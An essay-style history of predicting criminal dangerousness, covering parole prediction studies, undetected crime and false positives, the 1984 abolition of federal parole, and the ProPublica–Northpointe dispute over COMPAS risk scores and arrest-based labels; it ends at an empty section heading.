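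Another of the studies followed more than 4,000 young offenders for 15 months after their release from the California Youth Authority. Only 104 of them, about one in forty, returned for a violent offense. The researchers had unusually full biographies, psychiatric diagnoses and psychological tests to work with. In 1975 the sociologist David Greenberg worked through what a parole board could have done with this information. Greenberg, in *The Incapacitative Effect of Imprisonment*, reports the following choices:

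| Whom the board would keep confined | Violent reoffenders held | Others held for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a history of violence | about half | 19 |
| Everyone referred to a psychiatrist over potential violence | 16 of 104 | 15 |
| Those picked out by a statistician's best formula | 7.7% | 12 |
| Those a psychologist hoped a future index could pick out | about half | 8 |

The last row is a projection of what further research might achieve, and even there eight of every nine people held would not have returned for violence.

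Von Hirsch, a lawyer who directed a privately funded study group on imprisonment, argued that better tests would not remove the difficulty. He borrowed a 1954 example from the psychologist Albert Rosen. Rosen imagined a hospital system with 12,000 psychiatric patients, of whom 40 would kill themselves, and a test that correctly classified 75% of each group, suicidal and not. The test would identify 30 of the 40 but also flag 2,990 of the other 11,960. With a higher threshold, it might find 24 of the 40 and flag 1,196 others. Rosen estimated that at a threshold high enough to clear 99.5% of the patients who were not suicidal, the test would find one suicidal patient and flag 60 others.

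The cause is the low base rate, as with the HIV tests in East Africa. If half the patients had been suicidal, the first test would have been wrong about only a quarter of those it flagged. Von Hirsch considered two ways for a parole board to reach a higher base rate. It could apply the test only to a high-risk group, but the most violent group in the California data had a rate of 6.2% and accounted for only 15% of the violence. Or it could try to predict any parole violation, since 39.9% of the young Californians committed one. The state would then confine people, perhaps for life, to prevent petty thefts and breaches of parole rules.

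Von Hirsch's main objection to preventive confinement did not depend on the exact ratio of wrongly to rightly confined people. American law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody would relax that rule just because doing so would convict more guilty people than innocent ones. A man who has served his full term for robbery cannot be imprisoned for an old murder he did not commit. Von Hirsch asked why the state should be allowed to hold him for a future murder he would not commit.

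He also explained why officials would tend to confine too many people. A board's mistake becomes widely known when a man it releases kills someone, but nothing reveals the mistake when it keeps a harmless man in prison. Chicago editors in the 1930s could report plenty of crimes by parolees, but they had no way to know which prisoners would have committed no crimes if released.

Von Hirsch accepted that, for most types of crime, police catch only a small share of offenders. He used this to argue against relying on prison, because locking up the few who are caught may protect the public very little. People who wanted longer sentences shared his belief about detection but drew the opposite conclusion.

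### Asking offenders what they had done

Some of the early research on undetected crime also came from people who wanted to keep offenders out of institutions. Erickson and Empey ran a program in Provo, Utah, that treated persistent offenders in the community, including some who would otherwise have been locked up. For *Court Records, Undetected Delinquency and Decision-Making* (1963), they interviewed 180 boys aged 15 to 17: 50 who had never been to court, 30 who had been once, 50 repeat offenders on probation and 50 in custody. They asked each boy how often he had committed each of 22 offenses, then compared his account with the court files. Every boy who had been to court admitted it and described the charge.

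None of the boys Erickson and Empey studied claimed to have obeyed every law. After the researchers scaled up the smallest group to match the others, the boys' accounts totaled 24,199 thefts, including 15,175 of items worth less than two dollars. Boys with no court record admitted so many offenses that the usual division of young people into delinquents and nondelinquents seemed to the researchers an oversimplification. This weakens the case for treating boys with a court record as a different kind of person.

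The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, used the same method for a different purpose. It began studying habitual offenders in 1975 with money from the Justice Department, and later in the decade surveyed about 2,200 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas. Greenwood and Abrahamse (1982), in *Selective Incapacitation*, found that the number of crimes varied widely from man to man. Half of those who committed robbery reported fewer than five a year, but the top tenth reported more than 87. Half the burglars reported fewer than six burglaries a year, and the top tenth reported more than 230.

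Imprisonment prevents more crime when the prisoner would otherwise have committed a lot of it. Greenwood and Abrahamse used a simple model of this effect. Let λ be the number of crimes a man commits in a year of freedom, *q* the chance that any one crime leads to arrest and conviction, *J* the chance that a conviction leads to incarceration, and *S* the average time served in years. The crime he commits, as a share of what he would commit if nobody ever locked him up, is

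1 / (1 + λqJS)

In their example a man commits ten crimes a year, *q* is 3%, *J* is 50% and *S* is two years. The share is then 1/1.3, so imprisonment prevents 23% of his crimes. The model assumes that prison neither reforms nor hardens him, and that no one else commits crimes in his place.

Changing only λ in that example shows why the RAND figures attracted so much interest. Doubling the time served from two years to four prevents one additional robbery every two years if the man would commit five a year, and about ten additional robberies every year if he would commit 87. A state that could tell these men apart could shorten one sentence, lengthen the other, and have fewer robberies with the same number of prisoners, a policy called selective incapacitation.

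To tell them apart, Greenwood and Abrahamse gave a convicted robber or burglar one point for each of seven facts. Three came from his criminal record: an earlier conviction for the same type of crime, a conviction before he was 16, and time in a state or federal juvenile institution. He also got a point if he had been locked up for more than half of the two years before his arrest, and another if he had been employed for less than half of them. The last two points were for using heroin or barbiturates as a juvenile and for using either in the last two years. Greenwood estimated that sentencing by this scale could cut robbery in California by 20% without adding to the prison population. The number of inmates in American prisons had grown from 196,000 in 1972 to 437,000 in 1983. Several state legislators introduced bills based on the idea before anyone had tested the scale on a new group of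 offenders.

The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, asked for a reanalysis. Visher, in *The Rand Inmate Survey* (1986), reanalyzed the prisoners' original answers and found a smaller reduction in robbery. The earlier 20% estimate had depended heavily on the few men who reported huge numbers of crimes, and there were reasons to distrust some of those reports. In California and Michigan, only 49% of the prisoners first chosen had agreed to take part. When RAND checked the answers, 83% of respondents passed the check for internal consistency, but only 56% passed the check against official files. The men who gave consistent answers also appeared less likely to report very high crime rates.

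Some of those failures came from missing records rather than the prisoners' answers, since many prisoners reported juvenile convictions that their files did not contain. That is also a problem for a judge, who would have to score defendants from those files. A prisoner filling in a research questionnaire also has much less reason to lie about heroin than a defendant who knows that the answer could add years to his sentence. The scale sorted men by what they said they had done before their arrest, so it had not yet predicted anything. Those men were all in prison already, whereas many of the people a judge sentences never go to prison.

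### Were the false positives really innocent?

Everyone who measured wrongful predictions had to decide who had turned out not to be dangerous, and nearly all relied on arrests, convictions or returns to custody. Monahan, a psychologist, summarized eight studies in which between 54% and 99% of the people predicted to be violent were false positives, but he warned that many of these people "may be leading active careers in violent crime" without having been caught. A survey in eight cities found that victims reported 40 to 50% of violent crimes to the police, and police made an arrest in 27% of the robberies they knew about. Officers sometimes took violent people to a hospital instead of charging them. In a Los Angeles study, a third of the people police brought to one psychiatric unit had behaved aggressively, and none of those incidents led to an arrest.

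The earlier example of 1,000 parolees shows how large the effect can be. Of these, 400 reoffend and the authorities detect half of them, while 5% of the other 600 are wrongly recorded as failures. Suppose an instrument flags 300 of the parolees, of whom 180 reoffend. Suppose also that the errors in the files are independent of the flag, so that a reoffender is equally likely to be caught, flagged or not.

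| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Parolees | 300 | 700 |
| Reoffend | 180 | 220 |
| On file as failures | 96 | 134 |
| Failure rate on file | 32% | 19% |
| True reoffending rate | 60% | 31% |

The files record failures for 96 of the 300 people flagged: 90 of the 180 who reoffended and 6 who did not. An evaluator with only the files would therefore conclude that 204 of the flags, or 68%, were wrong, when the true number is 120, or 40%. The 204 include the other 90 reoffenders, whose new crimes were not recorded.

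Independence is a strong assumption. With the same instrument and the same parolees, the measured share of wrong flags changes with the detection rate. If parole officers watch flagged men more closely and detect 70% of the reoffenders among them, the share falls to 56%. If the instrument picks out experienced criminals who are good at avoiding arrest, and officers detect only 30%, the share rises to 80%.

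This gives defenders of prediction a serious reply to the published error rates, but it helps some studies much more than others. If the authorities miss the same share of offenders among people predicted to be dangerous and people predicted to be safe, and false records are rare, both recorded rates fall in proportion and their ratio stays the same. Monahan describes a study of almost 600 offenders in which psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers examined each man. Of the men they considered dangerous who were later released, 34.7% were found to have committed a serious assault within five years, compared with 8% of those they considered safe. The clinicians could clearly distinguish the two groups to some degree. If only half of the assailants were caught, the clinicians were right about 69% of the men they called dangerous, rather than about one in three.

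In the New York study of unfit defendants, by contrast, the "dangerous" group had slightly fewer rearrests for violence than the other group. Counting undetected crime would make the prediction successful only if the "dangerous" defendants were much better at escaping arrest. The argument from undetected crime is also weak for homicide, because police cleared 79% of murders. Greenberg studied 25,602 men paroled across the country in 1970. Within a year, 40 were back in prison over a new homicide, and only six of the 40 had originally gone to prison for a violent offense. Keeping every violent offender locked up would have meant holding several thousand men to stop those six.

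One answer critics of confinement gave to the argument about undetected crime was that unrecorded crimes may be minor, as most of the Utah boys' thefts were. The RAND figures partly support this. With a 3% chance of arrest and conviction per robbery, a man who commits 87 robberies a year has a 93% chance of being convicted at least once that year, and a man who commits five has a 14% chance. So the robbers missing from the records are mostly the less active ones. But five robberies a year are not minor to the victims, and a prediction that such a man would rob again was correct.

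The measured accuracy of a prediction also depends on how violence is defined. Monahan cites one attempt at prediction in which 16% of the people flagged went on to commit a homicide, assault or rape. The figure rose to 53% when the researchers also counted robbery, weapon offenses, all sex offenses and disturbing the peace. Anyone who defends a prediction by pointing to unrecorded offenses has to say which offenses would justify keeping a person locked up.

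The other answer was that the state may not confine anyone for a crime it cannot prove. Monahan wanted researchers to ask former prisoners about undetected violence, but he agreed that the resulting estimates were for research only and that due process ruled out using them to decide an individual case. This answer deliberately protects people who are guilty as well, as the reasonable doubt rule does in a criminal trial. It does not help in judging how accurate a prediction is. An opponent of preventive confinement can accept that 90 of the 204 apparent false positives had reoffended and still object to holding any of them.

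Parole boards did not always observe this limit. Greenberg repeats the story of a California parolee with a burglary record whom police stopped near his home late one evening because of a break-in a few blocks away. He had an alibi, and the judge dismissed the charge and reprimanded the officers. The parole board sent him back to prison anyway, and one member told him that beating the charge in court did not mean he was not guilty. The member was in effect treating the dismissal as a missed case, but if the judge was right, the board had created a false record.

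The National Research Council's panel on criminal careers brought together people who had argued over these questions for years, including a police chief, a prosecutor, a judge and academics with varied politics. *Criminal Careers and "Career Criminals"* (Blumstein, Cohen and colleagues, 1986) reports that the members largely agreed on the evidence and disagreed on the ethics. Some objected to any use of predictions in criminal justice, and others wanted to put even weak results to use quickly. Most accepted prediction as long as nobody's punishment was unjust for the offense already committed. The members had read the same studies and drawn similar conclusions, so their disagreement could not have been mainly about detection rates.

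### What a parole agency counted as success

The two research programs also had to work with official outcomes that mixed new crimes with broken rules. From 1958, California's prison researchers developed a "base expectancy" score that gave prisoners points for things like five years without an arrest or no history of opiate use. A parolee had a favorable outcome if he went two years without returning to any prison, receiving a jail sentence of 90 days or more, or absconding for over six months.

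Greenberg tested this score on 5,910 men paroled in 1967, but counted only returns to prison for a new felony. Of the men in the two worst score groups, 87% had no new felony commitment within two years, compared with 88% expected if men were chosen at random. The score did little better than chance, but it had been built to predict a different outcome, and a man whom the board sent back early for breaking a parole rule had less time to commit a felony. Among men paroled the year before, 36% had returned to prison within two years for any reason, three times the rate of new felony commitments in the 1967 group. High-risk men may have been especially likely to go back for a technical violation, and Greenberg would then have counted them as successes.

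His national figures show how much the recidivism rate depended on its definition. Of the men paroled in 1970, 18.9% were back in prison within a year. Only a quarter of those returned had a new major conviction, and half were not suspected of a new offense. Greenberg put the rate of known involvement in serious crime at 5 to 8%. He observed that hard-liners cited the higher recidivism figures as proof that sentences should be longer, while reformers cited them to get money for rehabilitation. He thought both groups were frightening the public with numbers that the parole system had largely produced itself.

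In *Personal Characteristics and Parole Outcome*, a guide for parole board members written in the 1960s, Glaser and O'Leary repeated Van Vechten's point about close supervision and warned readers not to compare one state's rate with another's. Agencies could also change the numbers directly. California officials had hoped that giving each parole officer fewer parolees would reduce recidivism. When it did not, Greenberg reports, the head of the agency told its units to compete for the lowest rate of technical violations.

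The problem is worst in studies of whether parole supervision works, because a person released without supervision has no parole rules to break. In *Another Look At the Effectiveness of Parole Supervision*, Gottfredson, Mitchell-Herzfeld and Flanagan (1982) followed three groups from one northeastern state's prisons for five years: people released on parole, people released conditionally, and people who had served their full terms. They found that their conclusions depended on how they treated technical violations. Counting every violation makes supervision look harmful, but leaving out technical violations can make it look better than it is, because some parolees return to prison before they have had time to commit a new crime. With either method, supervision had small effects on reoffending overall.

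Some officials defended returning rule-breakers to prison by arguing that a technical violation is an early sign of crime. Greenberg cites a contrary finding from California, where technical violators kept on parole were no more likely to be rearrested than people who had just left prison.

The federal government's instrument had the same mixture. In the early 1970s, the researchers Peter Hoffman and James Beck developed the Salient Factor Score for the United States Board of Parole, which used the score and the seriousness of the offense to set guidelines for how long a prisoner should serve. The score ran from 0 to 11, with higher scores indicating better prospects. Points depended on factors such as past convictions, drug use and employment. In the studies behind the score, an outcome was favorable if, for two years after release, the person received no new sentence of 60 days or more,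 did not return to prison for a technical violation, and had no outstanding warrant for absconding.

A parolee convicted of theft and jailed for 30 days could therefore count as a success, while one who went back to prison for leaving the district without permission counted as a failure. The cutoffs were also a choice. A parolee with a 75-day jail sentence and no other trouble was a failure under the federal definition but a success under California's.

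## How left and right ended federal parole, 1971 to 1987

In *Abolish Parole?*, an article from June 1975, United States Board of Parole chairman Sigler described an endless flow of critical articles, adverse court decisions and bitter letters from convicts arriving on his desk. The board had recently begun using the Salient Factor Score. Some critics of parole thought boards kept people locked up on worthless forecasts, and others thought boards released people who went straight back to crime. Both groups feared errors of prediction, the first false positives and the second false negatives. In 1984 Congress voted, with support from both sides, to abolish parole for new federal offenses.

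### The complaint that boards held people too long

*Struggle for Justice* (1971) was written by a working party of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, and several of the writers were convicts. The report attacked what it called the individualized treatment model, in which a court imposes an indefinite prison term, staff treat the prisoner much like a hospital patient, and a board releases him once he seems cured. It called the model "systematically discriminatory in administration" because officials looked for signs of a cure in the habits of white, middle-class people like themselves, so a poor or nonwhite prisoner who refused to cooperate looked like a bad risk. The New York Review of Books quoted the report at length in a March 1972 review.

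A former convict had told the reviewer about one such prisoner, a first offender serving one to fifteen years in San Quentin for burglary. He would ordinarily have won parole after about a year, but he refused to attend group therapy. The board gave him no release date for eight years, and he escaped in the ninth. Some sentences had no upper limit. The Harvard Crimson's *For As Long As You Breathe* (1971) describes how George Jackson came to serve one year to life for a $70 gas station robbery.

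The authors' main evidence came from California, which one sociologist's comparison of prison systems had ranked at the top for its emphasis on treatment. Over the two decades in which the state introduced group therapy and similar programs, the median term of prisoners leaving for the first time rose from 20 months to 36, twice the national average. About 40% of parolees went back to prison throughout. The rise in the median suggests that the programs lengthened terms, although it would also have risen if courts had begun sending fewer petty offenders to prison. The steady return rate is weaker evidence, because it included returns for technical violations.

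The working party wanted short, fixed sentences that depended only on the crime, and it wanted the state to call them punishment. Prisoners could choose to take classes or therapy, but this would not affect their release date. The working party also wanted to abolish parole and release people without supervision. Many liberals disagreed. Ramsey Clark, a former attorney general, had praised the indeterminate sentence for protecting the public while leaving every prisoner some chance of release. But opinion was moving toward the working party. Von Hirsch had argued that forecasts of rare violence mostly pick out harmless people, and in 1976 his study group also proposed fixed terms.

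### The complaint that offenders went free

James Q. Wilson, a professor of government at Harvard, made the best-known conservative case in *Thinking About Crime* (1975). Goldwin (1975), a White House adviser, sent President Ford an article that Wilson had adapted from the book, and Ford returned it with the note "Most interesting and helpful." Wilson argued that governments know how to lock people up but not how to remove the causes of crime or reform criminals. He cited a study of nearly 10,000 Philadelphia boys, in which the 6% with five or more offenses accounted for over half the recorded delinquency and about two-thirds of the violent crime. Another study estimated that serious crime in New York State would fall by two-thirds if everyone convicted of a serious offense spent three years in prison. Wilson thought the effect would be sizable even if the true reduction were half as large.

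Wilson accepted that very few serious crimes lead directly to an arrest, but he argued that repeat offenders commit so many crimes that the police eventually catch most of these offenders. On this view, official records include most serious criminals even though they omit most crimes, so the courts already know whom to confine. Wilson's complaint was that judges did too little with the people the records identified.

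Wilson reported that more than 90% of Los Angeles burglars with a major prior record received no state prison sentence. In Manhattan in 1973, 81% of felony arrests ended in a discharge or a guilty plea to a misdemeanor. He blamed a shortage of prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges. Some of the discharges may also have corrected mistaken arrests.

Wilson criticized parole boards less than he criticized lenient judges. He did call parole supervision a "pointless indignity," a view close to the Quaker working party's. Reason's *On Crime and Punishment*, a review of a later edition of his book, lists fixed terms without parole for high-rate offenders among his proposals. According to the public broadcaster KQED, conservatives in California said that parole boards released prisoners too early, while liberals said that the boards' decisions often discriminated by race.

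### One remedy for two complaints

A fixed sentence could satisfy both groups because release would no longer depend on a forecast. Suppose ten men receive one to fifteen years for burglary. The parole board releases eight after 18 months and holds the other two for nine years because it thinks they are dangerous. One critic objects to the two long terms because the forecast behind them may well be wrong. Another objects to the eight short terms because some of those men will burgle again. If all ten served the same fixed term, there would be no parole decision for either critic to object to.

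The remaining question is how long the fixed term should be. Under the board, the ten men serve a total of 30 years. A fixed term of 18 months would cut that to 15. A three-year term would keep it at 30, but eight of the ten men would serve twice as long as before. A five-year term would raise it to 50. Whatever the length, the state will hold some men who would never have offended again and release others who will. A fixed sentence doesn't reduce either error, but officials are no longer responsible for predicting which men will reoffend.

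The two sides disagreed widely about how long sentences should be. The Quaker working party saw a median of 36 months as evidence of how badly California treated its prisoners. Wilson gave, as an example of a policy that could work, a three-year term for everyone convicted of a serious offense, though he suggested a range of perhaps one to five years to allow for differences between offenders. The Harvard Crimson's *Wilson's New Freedom* (1976) quotes his view that ideally every conviction for a "non-trivial offense" would bring some loss of liberty.

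### From California to Congress

Maine abolished parole in the mid-1970s, and in September 1976 California passed a law replacing its indeterminate sentences. Law enforcement groups, liberals concerned with due process and prisoners' supporters all backed the California law, but they had conflicting expectations of it. The legislature made a major change to the law before it took effect in July 1977, and many bills to lengthen terms followed. *Update on the impacts of California's determinate sentencing* (Peterson, 1980) credited the law with helping to stabilize the prison population and the length of terms, but noted that legislators had also passed separate laws requiring prison for certain offenses.

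California held about 21,000 prisoners during Jerry Brown's first governorship, when its determinate sentencing law passed, and 170,000 when he returned to office in 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Old Brown tries to fix a young Brown’s mistake* (2016) reports that by 2003 Brown was calling determinate sentencing an "abysmal failure." The early results suggest that the trouble came less from fixing sentences than from later legislatures raising them, which they could now do directly.

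The federal law took longer. In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, proposed a commission to write binding sentencing rules, because judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. *The Racial Antecedents to Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Murakawa 2006) traces the bills that followed. Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat from Massachusetts, held a dinner for Frankel in 1975 and then introduced a bill to create the commission. A 1977 version, written with the Arkansas conservative John McClellan, passed the Senate but not the House. The bills did not abolish parole until around 1980, when Kennedy introduced one with two conservative Republicans, Strom Thurmond and Orrin Hatch. Kennedy and Thurmond succeeded with the Sentencing Reform Act, which President Reagan signed on October 12, 1984, as part of a larger crime bill.

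Nagel's *Structuring Sentencing Discretion* (1990) lists disparity and dishonesty among the problems the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 was meant to fix. Federal prisoners could usually get parole after a third of their sentence, and in 1983 they served 45% of it on average, so a ten-year sentence typically meant four and a half years in prison. A conservative could see this as leniency the court had hidden from the public, and a liberal as arbitrary power over prisoners. The Senate's report on the bill also dismissed the theory of rehabilitation behind parole as "outmoded," according to Berman's *Reflecting on Parole's Abolition in the Federal Sentencing System*.

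McClellan and Thurmond had been attacking federal judges as lenient and out of touch since the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. Murakawa argues that they carried this complaint over to sentencing, and doubts that a change of ideas about rehabilitation brought the conservatives in. This helps explain why a bill to control judges appealed to two southern conservatives, but it explains less about California, where no southern senators were involved. It is also compatible with a sincere fear of crime. But if Murakawa is right, the federal coalition was partly an alliance against judges, which makes it a less pure example of an alliance between people with opposite fears about prediction.

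### Who chose the numbers

The Act left the length of most sentences to a new Sentencing Commission with seven voting members, while Congress kept its power to set minimum sentences by statute. Congress used that power before the commission had finished its work. The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 set mandatory minimums by drug quantity, and treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder.

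In a passage that The Sentencing Project (2024) quotes, the commission later explained that it had built the statutory minimums into the guidelines and extrapolated "upward and downward" to cover every drug quantity. The penalties Congress had chosen for some drug cases therefore shaped the sentences for all of them. The commission could instead have written lower guideline ranges for quantities below those that triggered a minimum.

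The guidelines also reduced the use of probation. GAO's *Sentencing Guidelines* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, reports the commission's projection that the share of tax offenders receiving probation with no confinement would fall from 57% to 3%, and the share of fraud offenders from 59% to 24%. According to Berman, the commission also kept judges from giving weight to mitigating facts such as past employment and family ties. The Quaker working party had wanted courts to judge the act and ignore "the whole person" so that officials could not punish people for being poor or different, but a rule of that kind in the guidelines also removed reasons for leniency.

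The new system applied to offenses committed on or after November 1, 1987. The old parole board, by then called the Parole Commission, continued to decide release dates for people sentenced under the earlier law.

### Time served and the prison population

*Time Served in Prison by Federal Offenders, 1986-97* (Sabol and McGready, 1999) compared people who entered federal prison before and after the change. For those still in prison, it estimated the time remaining.

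| | 1986 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 38.9 months | 53.9 months |
| Average time to be served | 20.7 months | 46.9 months |
| Drug offenders | 29.7 months | 66.2 months |
| Weapons offenders | 23.0 months | 74.5 months |
| Robbers | 73.5 months | 82.6 months |
| Property offenders | 18.4 months | 17.8 months |
| Federal prisoners at year's end | 38,156 | 98,944 |
| Those held for drug offenses | 14,976 | 58,610 |

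Before the Act, a 39-month sentence meant about 21 months in prison. Under the new rules people had to serve at least 87% of their sentence, so the same sentence meant 34 months. To keep time served at its old level, judges would have had to cut the average sentence to about 24 months, but it rose to 54.

Sabol and McGready attribute 61% of the increase in time served to the larger share of each sentence that people had to serve, 19% to longer sentences, and the rest to changes in who went to prison. These percentages depend partly on the order of the calculation, because time served is the sentence length multiplied by the share served. In a calculation using only the overall averages, the larger share accounts for 13 of the 26 additional months if it is applied before the change in sentence length, and 18 if it is applied after. In all of these calculations, the end of parole without a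 matching cut in sentences accounts for at least half the increase.

About 65% of the growth in the number of prisoners came from longer stays, 26% from more investigations, and 15% from sending a larger share of convicted people to prison. Smaller factors partly offset these increases. Drug offenders made up 72% of the additional prisoners and violent offenders only 4%. The Quaker working party had wanted drug addiction to stop being a crime. The street robberies and burglaries that worried Wilson are mostly state crimes, so federal courts never handled many of them. But a federal drug offender entering prison in 1997 could expect to serve almost twice Wilson's illustrative three years.

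Even though Wilson and the working party both disliked supervision, courts kept placing people under it after prison. The number of people under federal supervision in the community grew from 71,361 to 90,751, and recorded violations rose from 7,299 to 13,217.

### Other causes of the severity

Federal punishment was already getting harsher while parole still existed. GAO reports that the prison population grew from about 24,000 in 1980 to 39,000 in 1986. Average drug sentences rose from 55.5 months in 1981 to 73 in 1987, according to TRAC's *Federal Drug Sentences*, a table compiled from court data. Some of the later growth would probably have happened without the Act.

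Rising crime is part of the explanation, but it explains what voters wanted better than it explains the number of cases. Federal investigations rose by 22% between 1986 and 1997, while the prison population rose by 159%. Investigations are also a poor measure of drug crime, because they depend on what agents and prosecutors choose to pursue. The national violent crime rate peaked in 1991, but the time new federal prisoners could expect to serve kept rising until 1996. Fear of crime may still have made long sentences popular with legislators, and that fear could easily have outlasted the rise in crime.

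There is a stronger case that mandatory minimums caused prison growth. In 1987 the Sentencing Commission forecast that the new drug law would cause 40 to 48% of the growth over the next decade, additional prosecutions 38 to 47%, and the guidelines only 5 or 6%. These figures seem to conflict with Sabol and McGready's because the two studies attribute the same months in prison to different causes. A drug offender with a five-year minimum could leave after 20 months if he were paroled after a third of his sentence, but would stay for 52 if he had to serve 87% of it. The commission's forecast attributes the additional time mainly to the drug law, while Sabol and McGready attribute much of it to the larger share of the sentence served.

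According to TRAC, the average drug sentence rose only from 73 months in 1987 to 79 months in 1997. Over the same years, Sabol and McGready found that the time drug offenders could expect to serve more than doubled, from 32 months to 66. Offenders served much more of each sentence because parole was gone, and the mandatory minimums help explain why sentences did not get shorter to compensate.

Berman does not believe that abolishing parole caused most of the growth in the federal prison population, because prisons also filled in many states that kept parole. This is the best evidence against blaming the coalition for that growth. Congress could also have barred parole for drug offenders alone. But Berman thinks abolition made other mistakes harder to correct, since no board could later shorten a sentence that turned out to be too long. Sigler had warned of this in 1975, when he described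 some American penalties as "savage in their severity" and parole as a way to soften them.

Tonry (2013) separates a mainly liberal movement for fairness, which lasted from 1975 to the mid-1980s, from a later campaign for longer and more certain prison terms. The Sentencing Reform Act came at the end of the first period, and people who wanted longer and more certain terms controlled much of what followed. Kennedy and Thurmond could agree to abolish parole without agreeing on how long anyone should be in prison, which left that decision for later. When a coalition forms to reject a method, the partner with more influence over the later decision gets most of the benefit. Liberals in the 1980s would have gained more from a cap on total prison time, or a rule that sentences must get shorter as prisoners served a larger share of them, than from a promise of consistency.

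One case cannot show that such coalitions usually lead to harsher punishment. There is no federal system that kept parole through the same years to compare it with, and joint opposition can also leave an old system in place, as it did in California's 2020 bail referendum. The people who bargained in the Senate were also not quite the same people who had made the arguments. Kennedy's main concern was disparity between sentences, while the Quaker working party had wanted much shorter terms as part of the same change.

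Forecasts of danger eventually returned to federal release decisions. The Sentencing Commission lowered its ranges for crack offenses in 2007 and 2011 and for drug offenses more broadly in 2014, and later let people already in prison ask for the same reductions. Berman calls this a kind of "parole light." The commission told judges that no prisoner was entitled to a shorter sentence and that they should consider the danger a prisoner might pose to the community before granting one.

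## COMPAS and the gap between rearrest and reoffending, 2016 to 2026

By the 2010s many county courts were buying risk predictions from software companies. One of the most widely used was Northpointe's COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The dispute that followed fed campaigns for and against bail tools. The participants argued about how to count prediction errors, and for several years few of them asked about errors in the label.

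### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, according to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters matched these people by name and date of birth to county court records running through April 1, 2016. They counted a person as having reoffended if he had a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, so ProPublica treated anyone with a 5 or more as flagged. The rates below come from its counts for the people it could follow for two years.

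| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but false positives were more common among Black defendants and false negatives were more common among white defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex who had similar prior records and the same outcome over the next two years.

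Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. As Fogliato and colleagues recount, the company's researchers argued that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that 63% and 59% are close. They also showed that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race. In ProPublica's own analysis, COMPAS put two people of the same race in the right order of risk about 62% of the time for both races. Other critics of ProPublica tested calibration and found that COMPAS passed. The scores were not calibrated by sex, however. Among people rated high-risk, 61% of men reoffended within two years by ProPublica's estimate, but only 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

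Both sides' arithmetic was correct, because the two tests conflict whenever recorded base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Let *r* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *h* the share of flagged people who have one, and *m* the share of rearrested people whom the tool did not flag. The false positive rate must then equal r/(1 − r) × (1 − h)/h × (1 − m). In Broward County, r/(1 − r) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white ones. Even if *h* had been 63% and *m* 28% for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones. Northpointe could have closed that gap only by letting the share of flagged people who were rearrested differ by race, or by missing a larger share of rearrests in one group.

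*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the recorded base rates were too high because of a mistake in assembling the data. ProPublica dropped people with no new arrest if it had followed them for less than two years, but kept people with a new arrest however recently they had been scored. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, which was Northpointe's measure. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, so the excess of rearrested people in the data has little effect on them.

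Other clerical errors affected individual labels. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that it had attached the wrong records to about 4% of people, usually because of a misspelled name or a wrong birth date. It also took its criminal records from a single county, so an arrest in Miami might not have appeared.

### The outcome that neither side questioned

Northpointe and ProPublica both equated reoffending with a new arrest. Northpointe's own validation study had defined recidivism as a fingerprintable arrest that led to a charge and a filing. ProPublica adopted much the same definition so that it could test the product on the company's terms, which was a fair way to check Northpointe's claims. But when ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had wrongly flagged a defendant, it meant that the defendant had no new arrest on file, and some of those defendants had probably committed crimes.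 ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who suspected that bias in the American justice system might "distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism," but it did not pursue the point in its own analysis.

A tool can look fair when it is not if police catch reoffenders at different rates in different groups. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, 40% of each group reoffends, and police never arrest an innocent person. Police catch 60% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second.

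| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Arrested | 240 | 160 |
| Reoffend without arrest | 160 | 240 |
| Recorded rate | 24% | 16% |
| True rate | 40% | 40% |

A tool calibrated to arrests gives the first group an average score of 24% and the second an average of 16%. It rates the first group as 50% riskier than the second, although the two are equally dangerous, and it would still pass a calibration test perfectly. If the tool based its scores only on group membership, and a judge detained everyone with a score above 20%, the judge would jail the whole first group and release the whole second.

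Every arrest in this example is correct, so correcting the labels could only raise scores. Both groups would rise to the same 40%, and the second group's scores would rise more than the first's. A court that kept its threshold at 20% would then jail everyone. Whether the correction leads to more or fewer people in jail depends on where the court sets the threshold.

False arrests could produce the same recorded rates. Suppose police catch 40% of reoffenders in both groups but also arrest 80 of the 600 people in the first group who did not reoffend. The first group then has 160 true arrests and 80 false ones, so its recorded rate is again 24%, while the second group's is still 16%. The right correction here is to delete the 80 false records, which lowers the first group's scores. A critic who sees only the two recorded rates can't tell which correction to ask for.

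### How few hidden offenders it takes

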